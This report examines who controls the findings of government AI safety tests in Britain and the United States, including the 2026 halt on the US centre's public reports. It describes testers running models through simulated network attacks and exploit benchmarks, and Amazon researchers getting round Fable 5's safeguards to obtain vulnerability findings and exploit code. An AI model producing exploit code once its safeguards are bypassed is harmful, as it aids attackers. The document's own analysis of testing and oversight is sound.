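# Who controls the findings of government AI safety tests: political appointees or technical staff

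## How a government test becomes a finding, and who can change it

Since 2023, several governments have set up bodies to test frontier AI models, the most capable of their time, for abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a chemical weapon or break into a company's network. Britain launched the first in November 2023, inside its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It is now called the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The American one is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Department of Commerce. It began as the AI Safety Institute (US AISI), became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and took its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI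 National Security Testing* reports that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models that were still unreleased.

A finding states what a test showed about a model, along with the test's method and uncertainty. In April 2026, for example, UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. The model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The finding includes the testers' caveats as well as this score. As Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* recounted, the testers added that the network had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that the attacker faced no penalty for tripping an alarm.

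A release decision is separate from the finding. It is a choice to allow, delay, restrict or block a model. Publication authority comes between the two, and is the power to approve a finding for publication, amend its text, or withhold it. An official can hold one of these powers without the others. A security officer may be able to delete a paragraph but not rewrite the summary, and a press office can hold back a document it can't edit. Temporarily withholding the finding of a pre-deployment evaluation, a test done before the developer releases the model, can have much the same effect as suppressing it, since even a few weeks' delay can mean the finding arrives too late to inform the release decision.

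### Appointees and career staff

Political appointees are officials chosen by an elected leader or a minister, who can usually dismiss them at will. They normally leave when that leader or minister does. Career staff are civil servants who are hired on merit and stay when governments change. Some officials also have removal protection, which means the law lets their superiors dismiss them only for stated reasons.

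A testing body's staff, its director and the head of its parent department can be a mix of political appointees and technical staff. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, is an appointee. In May 2026, NIST described CAISI as working under his direction and said CAISI had renegotiated its agreements with companies to reflect his directives. The engineers who run a test several levels below him need not be appointees, and the director between them could come from either group. One person can also hold both a political and a technical role. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Jade Leung appears as both the prime minister's AI adviser and UK AISI's chief technology officer, though this is not evidence of interference.

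### One evaluation, from agreement to publication

In a hypothetical case, a company called Larch plans to release a model in eight weeks, and a testing centre in a commerce department wants to know how much the model could help an intruder inside a corporate network.

The centre first needs access to the model. Testing in the United States and Britain is voluntary, so Larch has the first veto. It can refuse, hand the model over late, or supply only the version with its safeguards on. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* asks developers for a version without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, a way to switch off other safeguards, and the ability to train the model further. In the US, developers often supply models with reduced safeguards or none. Larch's agreement also sets who will see the draft report and what counts as confidential, so a department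 head who dictates the terms can narrow the report before anyone has run a test. Outsiders see no sign of a refusal, and they see the terms only if the parties publish them.

The next step is choosing the tests, which research leads would normally do within a remit that the department sets. UK AISI looks at chemical, biological and cyber misuse, effects on society, autonomous behaviour and the strength of safeguards. The remit in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* emphasises "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and adds assessments of foreign models. Companies can also contribute tests. In October 2026 the AI company Scale published DualChem, a set of chemistry tests from a partnership with the American centre (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). If Larch's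 testers examine hacking but not whether the model deceives its users, there will be no finding on deception to withhold, and readers of the eventual report would have to notice for themselves that the topic is missing.

Technical staff then run the tests, usually under time pressure. UK AISI estimates that automated tests take a few days, or up to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. Manual probing takes one to two weeks, and a full exercise in which experts try to misuse the model can take several weeks. If Larch grants access only three weeks before launch, there is probably no time for the full exercise. A manager can also prevent it by declining to pay for it. The results also depend on which version of the model the testers get. When UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, the model finished the same network attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and in 3 of 10 it finished a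 second simulation that no model had solved before. A careful report gives the version, the number of attempts and the dates, and an outsider can see when these are missing.

Testers may draft the report before they have results. UK AISI writes, reviews and approves its experiments and a draft report, including the kind of headline statement it expects to make, before it connects the model. It calls this preregistration, and its research directors and outside advisers can ask for changes while there is still time to act on them. In Larch's case, the technical reviewers send the draft back because it treats a score on a few dozen tasks as a measure of general hacking ability. NIST raised a similar problem in February 2026. Jamison (2026) reported in *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* that the guidance distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from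 accuracy across the wider population of similar questions, and that the two can differ.

An amendment of that sort improves the finding, but outsiders would see no difference if a reviewer softened the text to please a superior, because neither change leaves a public trace. UK AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can game the tests (*AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, 2024). The policy is reasonable, but it leaves outsiders with no earlier draft to compare with the published finding.

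Larch then reviews the text to correct errors and mark trade secrets. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gave OpenAI their initial findings on its o1 model before the company released it. Whether Larch can insist on a cut or only request one depends on the agreement, though a company that can refuse the next test has leverage either way. Readers can often spot a cut made for secrecy, because a figure is missing or a vague phrase replaces a number, but they are unlikely to notice that an adjective was softened.

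Security review comes next. In the United States, the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) reserves the power to classify information for the president, the vice president, agency heads, officials whom the president designates, and others who hold a written delegation. A tester without that power who thinks a passage needs protection must send it to an agency with the power to classify it, which has 30 days to decide. If the report is due for release in eight weeks, the referral alone could delay it until it is no longer useful. If only a small part of a document is sensitive, classifiers must, whenever practicable, move that part to a classified addendum or otherwise produce a version for wider circulation. Readers may then see a mention of the addendum, whereas they may not learn that a report exists if officials classify all of it.

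Sign-off is the last step of clearance, the internal review a document must pass before release. The head of Larch's testing centre approves the report, then perhaps the head of the parent agency, then the department's policy and press offices or the secretary. Officials near the top of this chain can usually approve, amend, delay or withhold a report, and they seldom have to give reasons. For weeks, outsiders can't tell whether a report has been stopped or is still in review. They can find out sooner if the centre announces each test when it starts or commits to a publication date. The 2026 halt on CAISI's public reports is the main recent case of withholding at this level.

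The centre can also brief people privately, either instead of publishing or in addition to it. UK AISI aims to publish only a selected portion of its results, and the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes the institute's findings as feeding into work with AI companies, national security partners and foreign counterparts. With o1, the testers both briefed the developer and published. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* gives the model's release date as December 5, 2024. OpenAI had the initial findings before then, while UK AISI dates its public report to December 18. A private briefing may do more for safety than a public report, because Larch can fix a weakness before launch. But it also leaves legislators and customers unaware of the weakness, and they will learn of the briefing only if someone who was there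 mentions it.

### Findings and release decisions

The effort to keep findings apart from decisions is much older than AI testing. By the early 1980s, US agencies faced challenges to their rulings on saccharin, formaldehyde insulation, asbestos and many other substances, and Congress called for a study of how to make the science behind such rulings more reliable. The resulting report, the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), separated two activities. Risk assessment uses the facts to define the health effects of exposure to a hazard. Risk management weighs the policy alternatives and picks an action, taking into account social, economic and political concerns. The Environmental Protection Agency adopted the distinction in 1984, and EPA (2015) divided participants into two groups by role.

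A finding about an AI model corresponds roughly to assessment, and a release decision to management. The committee divided a full assessment into four steps: whether a substance causes harm, how the harm varies with the dose, how much exposure people have, and an overall description of the risk and its uncertainties. A capability test covers something like the first step. Three successes in ten do not show how many attackers would get hold of Mythos Preview or how well their targets would defend themselves, and UK AISI accepts that it cannot turn test results into risk assessments without detailed models of how the harm would come about. The testers do not normally make the release decision. UK AISI disclaims responsibility for what developers release, and the two institutes warned readers of the o1 report not to take its results as an indication of whether the model was safe.

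The committee wanted to keep the assessment separate from the decision because, if people see economic or political considerations shaping the science, the assessment loses credibility and the decision may lose legitimacy. It thought the mere perception of such influence could do the same damage. Still, it did not call for an independent body, because its survey of agencies found no clear evidence that such influence depended on the degree of administrative separation. It also worried that a separate organisation would be slow and would lose touch with the officials who had to act.

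The committee asked instead for a written assessment, open to the public before the agency decides, and for review by outside scientists. In the National Academies' *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993), D. Warner North, who had sat on the committee, still described this as the main thrust of its work. By that standard, the public o1 report came 13 days late. The comparison is a little unfair, since the committee was considering a government's own decisions and OpenAI made the decision to launch o1.

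The committee also conceded that risk assessment always involves some policy. When data are lacking, scientists have to choose among several defensible inferences, and the committee called those choices "risk assessment policy" to distinguish them from larger political choices. AI testers make similar choices. Deciding to examine hacking before deception, for example, is partly a judgment about which harm matters more. UK AISI has worked towards capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that should trigger action to reduce a risk, and it wants to define in advance which results would count as crossing them. Whoever sets those criteria makes part of the release decision, possibly before seeing any test results.

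The boundary is hardest to police in the wording of summaries. The older version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer version in 6. Whoever writes the summary could fairly report that the newer version succeeded twice as often, or that ten attempts each are too few to tell whether it is better, because two equally able versions would show a gap at least that wide in about one comparison in four. (The newer version's success on the previously unsolved simulation is better evidence of a real gain.) An official who replaces the first description with the second has altered no data, and may sincerely believe that the change corrects an exaggeration.

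### Lawful grounds for withholding

Some secrecy is justified, because a report that explained exactly how to bypass a model's safeguards would teach readers to do it. US officials may classify information if they can identify or describe damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause, and if the information falls into a category set by executive order. These categories include the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems, scientific and technological matters that bear on national security, and weapons of mass destruction. Many of the more alarming AI findings could fit into them.

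Section 1.7 of the order bars officials from classifying information, or keeping it classified, to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to "prevent embarrassment to a person, organization, or agency", to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that needs no protection. It also bars them from classifying basic scientific research with no clear link to national security. Staff with authorised access who think a classification is improper may challenge it, and their agency must protect them from retribution and tell them of their right to appeal to an interagency panel. These limits also matter to people outside government who request documents under the Freedom of Information Act, because the Act's exemption for secrets, described in the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1*, covers only information that officials have properly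 classified under such an order.

The rule has a large gap for AI testing because it governs only classification. A department that withholds an unclassified report to avoid embarrassment does not break it. Motive is also hard to prove when a report contains both a real security concern and an embarrassing fact.

Trade secrets are a second ground for withholding information, and the Freedom of Information Act has a separate exemption for them and for confidential commercial information. Details of how Larch built its model would qualify easily. The case for hiding what the model can do is strongest before release, when knowledge of its capabilities is commercially valuable, and weakens once any customer can measure them. It may never weaken for models that CAISI tested but no company has released.

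The remaining ground for withholding findings is the agreement itself. A centre that promised Larch confidentiality has a reason to keep quiet even where no secrecy law applies, and Larch can decline the next test if the centre breaks that promise. How much a centre may publish therefore depends heavily on what its negotiators accepted at the start. Britain's stated policy is broad. UK AISI restricts the publication of "proprietary, sensitive, or national security-related information", and "sensitive" could cover much that is neither a trade secret nor a danger to the country.

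## The 2026 halt on public reports by the US testing centre

In June 2026, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models, according to unnamed people who spoke to The Wall Street Journal. The Journal's June 9 article also appeared in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The halt was either partial or short-lived, since CAISI published an assessment of a Chinese model on July 17 and another, written with UK AISI, on July 23. No later assessment is known.

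Officials could act quickly because Congress has never established the centre in statute. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the AI Safety Institute into CAISI without new legislation, and the U.S. Department of Commerce said at the time that CAISI would stay inside NIST. The centre's findings therefore depend on the internal rules of NIST and the department for protection.

### The ordinary route for a NIST report

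NIST normally reviews technical reports as scientific work. Supervisors and technical readers in the author's laboratory read the draft, and an editorial review board then checks its technical quality and compliance with NIST policy. Most of these reviewers are staff scientists, and they typically object to overstated conclusions or missing error bars.

The Commerce Department also has its own rule, Department Administrative Order 219-1, issued in 2008. The order creates a protected class of "fundamental research communications". To qualify, a document must present results of basic or applied research of a kind that scientists ordinarily publish, and contain nothing proprietary, classified or restricted by statute. The head of the agency or a designee must approve it in advance, but may not refuse because of what the research implies for policy, budgets or management. If the document itself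 discusses policy, budgets or management, it falls outside the class and public affairs officials have a say in it.

CAISI's reports are hard to classify under this scheme. Benchmark scores for a model that anyone can download look like fundamental research. A report on an unreleased American model would probably contain a company's proprietary information and so lose the protection. A report that advised businesses against Chinese software would lose it too. An official who wanted to withhold a report could often find a sentence in it that justified not treating it as research.

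Even on the scientific route, final approval rests with NIST's director, a political appointee chosen by the president with the Senate's consent. The order also binds only Commerce Department officials, whereas the June instruction came from the White House. It is unclear whether anyone at CAISI tried to invoke the order.

### What CAISI published before June

On September 30, 2025, CAISI published a comparison of American models with those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's models trailed in performance, cost, security and adoption. The evaluators also considered censorship in the models' answers a possible risk to developers, consumers and national security.

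Later reports indicate how quickly the centre worked. Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K2 Thinking on November 6, 2025, and CAISI evaluated it that month on hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics. It judged the model the most capable yet from a Chinese developer, though behind the leading American models. In April 2026 the centre tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, and on May 1 it published its estimate that the model was about eight months behind the frontier.

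These were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so CAISI needed no permission to test them and had no confidentiality agreement limiting what it could publish. In NIST's list of the centre's publications up to early June 2026, the recent model evaluations are of Chinese systems, and the joint pre-deployment tests of American systems date from when the centre was US AISI. Most of its 40-odd evaluations had therefore never been published, even before the halt.

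### A director's removal and a deleted web page

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, took over as CAISI's director in April 2026 and lost the post four days later. Published accounts agree that the White House was responsible but differ on whether it fired him or asked him to resign. The reason is less certain. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the removal partly to the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic, and the Journal article in Hindustan Times reports a similar view from unnamed officials. Neither names an official who gives that reason.

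It is reasonable to object to a director who recently worked for a company whose models he would be testing, but an agency can usually address this by keeping him out of decisions about that company. The White House has not said that it removed Burns for this reason, and the reported explanation concerns a quarrel with Anthropic. Nobody has linked his removal to a particular finding. But no statute specifically protects the director from removal, and Burns's successor, Chris Fall, took the job knowing how easily Burns had been removed.

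On May 5, the Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would hand over new models before release so that government scientists could test them for security flaws. By the afternoon of Monday, May 11, the link to the announcement led to an error message, and later to CAISI's website. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that neither the department nor the White House immediately responded to its questions. In June, the Journal's unnamed sources said White House officials had told CAISI to take the announcement down while work on an executive order about AI testing continued.

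Reuters could verify the deletion itself, but the account of the instruction behind it relies on unnamed sources. The deletion removed a public notice of upcoming tests. It did not change any findings, and there is no sign that it ended the agreements.

### The instruction to stop

President Trump signed the executive order on June 2. It directed the Treasury and two security agencies to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. About a week later, the Journal reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to stop publishing assessments while the government put the order into effect. CAISI continued testing models and working with other agencies.

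Cairncross is a presidential adviser with no formal power over CAISI, which reports through NIST to Lutnick. It is unclear whether Lutnick agreed to the halt, or whether anyone put the instruction in writing. If Lutnick agreed, the halt was an ordinary use of a department head's authority over publications. Otherwise, the centre's reports were stopped at the request of an official who had no formal power to order it.

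The Journal's sources described a dispute over who should do the testing. Cairncross and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted security to count for more in model evaluation, and some officials took the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over the testing itself. Others in the administration were annoyed because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, had talked to officials about preserving the centre's power. These accounts suggest that public reports stopped while appointees fought over the testing, not that the White House stopped them to spare a company an embarrassing result.

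The administration has given no detailed public explanation. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and that the whole administration was working closely together. She said Cairncross was doing excellent work to protect Americans while promoting innovation. In her statement, she neither confirmed nor denied the instruction.

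A pause could be defended on security grounds. Some American models could by then carry out cyberattacks, and a foreign intelligence service might have used precise public scores to identify which of them was most worth stealing. The government was also about to create a classified set of tests, and it might have wanted to decide which results were secret before a civilian centre published any more. A pause for these reasons could be sensible if it had an end date and a stated scope, but officials announced neither.

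The first objection from Congress came from Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, who wrote on June 26 to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He supported the administration's security aims and accepted a large role for the National Security Agency, but asked that CAISI continue its work and that officials let it publish "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports had warned American businesses about security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. He objected that the government was giving up something useful in its competition with China, and did not complain about political interference in science.

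### Two reports in July

Three weeks after Budd's letter, CAISI published a full report on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. There is no evidence that the letter prompted the report, but it shows what the centre could still publish after the reported halt.

The testers downloaded GLM-5.2, ran it on their own servers, and reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check that they had set it up correctly. They then compared it with other models on coding, hacking, science and mathematics. They combined the results using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. On the resulting scale, a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model scoring 400 points higher has about a 91% chance.

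By this measure GLM-5.2 was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. The results of individual tests are less uniform. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model scores 91.4% on a set of graduate-level science questions, close to the 92.9% of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, it scores 21.4%, compared with 57.2% for Mythos Preview. A summary could therefore make the two countries' models look nearly level or far apart, depending on which of these tests it relied on. The published summary gives the overall and hacking comparisons separately, and the appendix includes margins of error for the scores.

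The report also corrected a claim by Z.ai, which had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found that it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test the centre had built. The centre had kept the test private, so customers choosing a model could not have run it themselves.

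These published numbers make the broadest version of the security explanation for the June halt harder to defend. Mythos Preview was among the models whose hacking ability had alarmed officials, yet CAISI published its score for building software attacks. Officials may have lifted the halt by then, exempted reports on foreign models, or cleared this report specially. The Journal had reported that the halt would last while the government implemented the executive order, which it was still doing in July.

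Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16. CAISI (2026) completed its assessment on July 8 and published it on July 17. The full report is dated July 8 but gives Z.ai's stock-market value as of July 17, so somebody was still editing it on the day of release. Updating a company's market value is harmless, but it shows that a report's text can change after the date on its cover.

The second report came out much faster. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, and a week later the two governments' institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot planned to make the model downloadable by July 27, after which nobody could recall it. The report therefore gave companies a few days' notice that a more capable hacking tool was about to become freely available.

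The testers gave Kimi K3 the same simulated 32-step network attack that UK AISI had used on Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. In 41 ExploitBench tasks, it never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the leading American models did so in 20 tasks on average. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directed it and gave it a way in.

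Because they worked quickly, the testers ran only hacking tests and estimated the model's overall hacking ability from a single benchmark, so the estimate has a wide margin of error. They labelled the work preliminary and explained both limits, but they did not explain why GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in this report after scoring 21.4% in the one published six days earlier. A difference in set-up or scoring might account for the gap. They also refer to "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" without naming them, although the GLM-5.2 report had named and scored its American comparison models. The change could be due to the companies' agreements, the British institute's practice or a new American instruction.

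The GLM-5.2 assessment covers general ability, hacking, resistance to hijacking and safeguards against misuse, but it has no section on censorship or propaganda, which the 2025 DeepSeek report did cover. Under the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, CAISI was supposed to research Chinese models' alignment with Communist Party talking points and publish evaluations "as appropriate", a phrase that leaves officials free to publish nothing. The centre may have skipped the tests to save time, or run them and withheld the results, but the report doesn't show which.

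It is uncertain whether the centre has resumed publication since then. A copy of NIST's page for the centre from late November lists the GLM-5.2 report as the latest model assessment, but it omits the Kimi K3 report, so later reports may be missing too. The Associated Press wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The centre published reports in July, so this was not true of the whole period after June, though it may be true of the months after July. The public record on unreleased American models is as empty as it was before the halt.

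### Questions from Congress

Fall's resignation became public on July 20, between the two reports. He had served about three months. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became acting director of the centre, which still had no permanent head in November. This merges two steps in clearance, because the official who would normally approve the centre's reports from above now also runs the centre. A disagreement between the two directors can therefore no longer arise and alert others to a problem.

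Five Democratic senators wrote to six senior officials on August 3, in a letter available from Senator Schiff's office (2026). They were mainly concerned with the government's sudden restrictions on access to American models that summer. They did not raise the halt on reports, but some of their questions were relevant to it. They asked which agencies and officials evaluated a model's risk, which made the decisions, what role CAISI had, and whether independent experts could take part in the testing. They requested an unclassified reply within 30 days.

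The direct challenge came ten days later from Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Khanna (2026) asked Lutnick for the specific justification for removing the centre's leaders, deleting the page about the testing agreements and blocking its assessments. He also wrote that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing on propaganda and censorship, and asked whether it would test future Chinese models for them. He set a deadline of September 1 for the answers.

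Khanna's letter is good evidence of what Congress wanted to know but weaker evidence of what had happened, because it relies largely on the same press reports. It also contradicts itself about Fall's departure, describing it as a resignation in the opening paragraphs and as a White House ouster in the first question. The letter cites the Kimi K3 assessment, so Khanna knew that CAISI had not stopped reporting publicly altogether. His complaint about Chinese models was only that the centre had dropped one kind of finding.

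Neither letter could compel an answer. The Associated Press recalled the congressional questions in its November article without mentioning a reply from the administration.

### A new name and a line to the White House

In September 2026, Trump began calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence", and federal agencies followed. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence*, created in 2017, carried the new term by September 30. CAISI became CAISSI around this time. Khanna still used the old name in mid-August, and the new one was in use by October.

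The centre's formal duties seem to have changed little when it was renamed. Its published list of duties does not include reporting results to the public, so a director who wanted to resist another halt could not use that list to argue that the centre was obliged to publish.

In October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with several other officials. The force reports directly to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

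On November 8, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported the most serious claim about the centre's independence. Two former government officials said that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which AP did not identify. The two, whom AP described as having knowledge of the continuing conversations, spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre, and pointed instead to the new force and to a report on risks that Trump had commissioned from his council of science advisers.

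Critics told AP that the arrangement could politicise decisions about dangers such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, and that officials might alter or mute findings in deference to the technology industry. Neither AP nor the Journal reported that anyone had changed anything in the centre's reports. Altering findings would do a different kind of damage from stopping publication, because readers who learn that an official has changed one finding have reason to doubt the others. When a report is missing, readers know less but can still trust the reports they have.

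An informal reporting line makes that fear harder to dispel. A formal one would normally specify who receives a finding, at what stage, and whether the recipient may ask for changes. Outsiders' access to records also depends on which office is involved, because the Freedom of Information Act covers some White House offices but not those whose only function is to advise the president.

AP also reported an argument for the arrangement, that closer ties to the president's circle could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The point about prominence has some merit. Transformer found that CAISI played only a minor part in the summer's decisions about Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, even though its staff had apparently tested one of Anthropic's models days before it went offline. No law requires anyone in government or at the companies to heed the centre. Even if its testers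 protected their findings perfectly, it's possible that nobody important would read them, and closer ties to the White House could make that less likely.

The argument about money is weaker. Congress sets the centre's appropriation, which was $10 million in fiscal 2026 and in each of the two years before, a small fraction of its British counterpart's budget. Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, backed an increase before anyone reported the centre's informal line to the White House. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that he told a House hearing in July that the centre needs funds to recruit testers who could earn far more in industry. The centre evidently did not need to report to the White House to win that support. It could also, in principle, have influence and remain independent, since officials can read a finding early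 without gaining the power to change it or hold it back.

### The secret testing framework

Besides the halt on publishing test results, there is a separate dispute over the rules for testing. The June executive order required the administration to produce a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models, and officials met the deadline around the start of August. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that officials did not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Lawmakers were still asking about it two months later, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

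The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. Cairncross's office later sent the group a letter declining to produce key documents about the framework. The group shared the letter with The Information, which published *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. This refusal is better documented than the June halt because it is recorded in a letter from a government office. The documents concern how the government tests models, so withholding them does not show that anyone suppressed a result. But without the framework's rules, outsiders cannot tell who is entitled to see a finding, or whether officials followed their own procedure when a finding was not published.

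Democrats will have more power to investigate the halt from January, when they will chair the committees in both chambers. Khanna wrote as a member of the minority, which cannot issue subpoenas by itself. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The White House could resist a subpoena by claiming executive privilege, but a committee could still question Commerce Department officials under oath about who told CAISI to stop publishing, what reason they gave, and why two reports on Chinese models came out anyway.

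## Who decided on the release of Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

In June 2026, the US government restricted the release of American AI models for the first time. On June 12 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both models offline for all its customers. Two weeks later OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of customers at the government's request. CAISI tested models in both cases, but officials had stopped its public reports by then, and no published CAISI report on either case is known.

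### The June 2 executive order

Ten days before the export controls, President Trump had signed an executive order that was supposed to create an orderly process for such cases. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how well models can hack, and a voluntary framework under which companies could submit their models. The order would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but had ordinary hacking skills.

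Under the order, the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", in consultation with the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others at the Pentagon. The NSA's director is usually a serving general or admiral whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, so the post is neither clearly political nor clearly career. The commerce secretary, through NIST's director, has a say in the design of the process but isn't on the list of people to consult about a particular model. The order does not mention CAISI.

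Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. A public launch could come weeks later, although summaries often describe the period as 30 days before public release. The order sets no deadline for the government to finish testing or give an answer.

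The agencies control the results. They are to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not require them to publish findings, send them to Congress or explain a designation to the company concerned. Because the measuring process is classified, an official would probably have to get a result declassified before publishing it.

Under one clause of the order, officials cannot treat the section on frontier models as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. But that clause limits only that section, and another preserves the powers departments already have by law. These include the Commerce Department's power over exports, so the department could require a licence for a model without breaching the order.

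Officials finished the framework around the start of August and have kept it secret, so the order is the main public guide to how the process should work. The Anthropic and OpenAI cases both came before the framework.

### How Fable and Mythos went offline

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, a successor to the Mythos Preview that Anthropic had shown to a limited group in April. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic supplied it only to selected organisations that defend software. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block requests for help with hacking.

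Anthropic released Mythos and Fable on June 9. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that bypasses the safeguards across a wide range of tasks. Axios reported in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that, according to a source close to the company, Anthropic had told the government the launch date several times and nobody had objected.

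*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations that could use Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

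The immediate trigger was a report from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Bessent at the Treasury on June 11. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to an Anthropic source, at 1 p.m. they gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw it. A letter from Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

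The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it blocked access for everyone.

NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* names seven officials who took part in the discussions: Bessent, Lutnick, Cairncross, three White House aides, and Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. None of them worked for CAISI. Transformer reports that Fall, CAISI's director at the time, was briefed on the model's capabilities, and that his staff had apparently tested the model days earlier, but that the tests had little effect on the outcome.

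Lutnick's letter gave no specific reason for the controls. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. In July, Kessler denied to a House committee that the decision had rested on a phone call and attributed it to "our evaluation of the risks", according to S&P Global (2026). When members asked whether his own bureau had done the analysis, he said the department's assessment function belonged to CAISI. His answer implies that the controls were based on a CAISI finding, but it doesn't establish that CAISI had examined the bypass or thought it serious.

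Kessler also confirmed that there had been no interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary applications for export licences, but they do not have to approve a letter telling one company that it needs a licence. The Commerce Department could therefore act within a day, without first showing its evidence to technical staff in other departments.

### What the bypass showed

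Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tried could write the same exploit code. Anthropic concluded that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, thought the government's response was out of proportion to what the report contained.

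Officials thought Anthropic was too dismissive. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that there would have been no controls if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, relayed Politico's report that officials saw Amazon's findings as proof of a national security concern.

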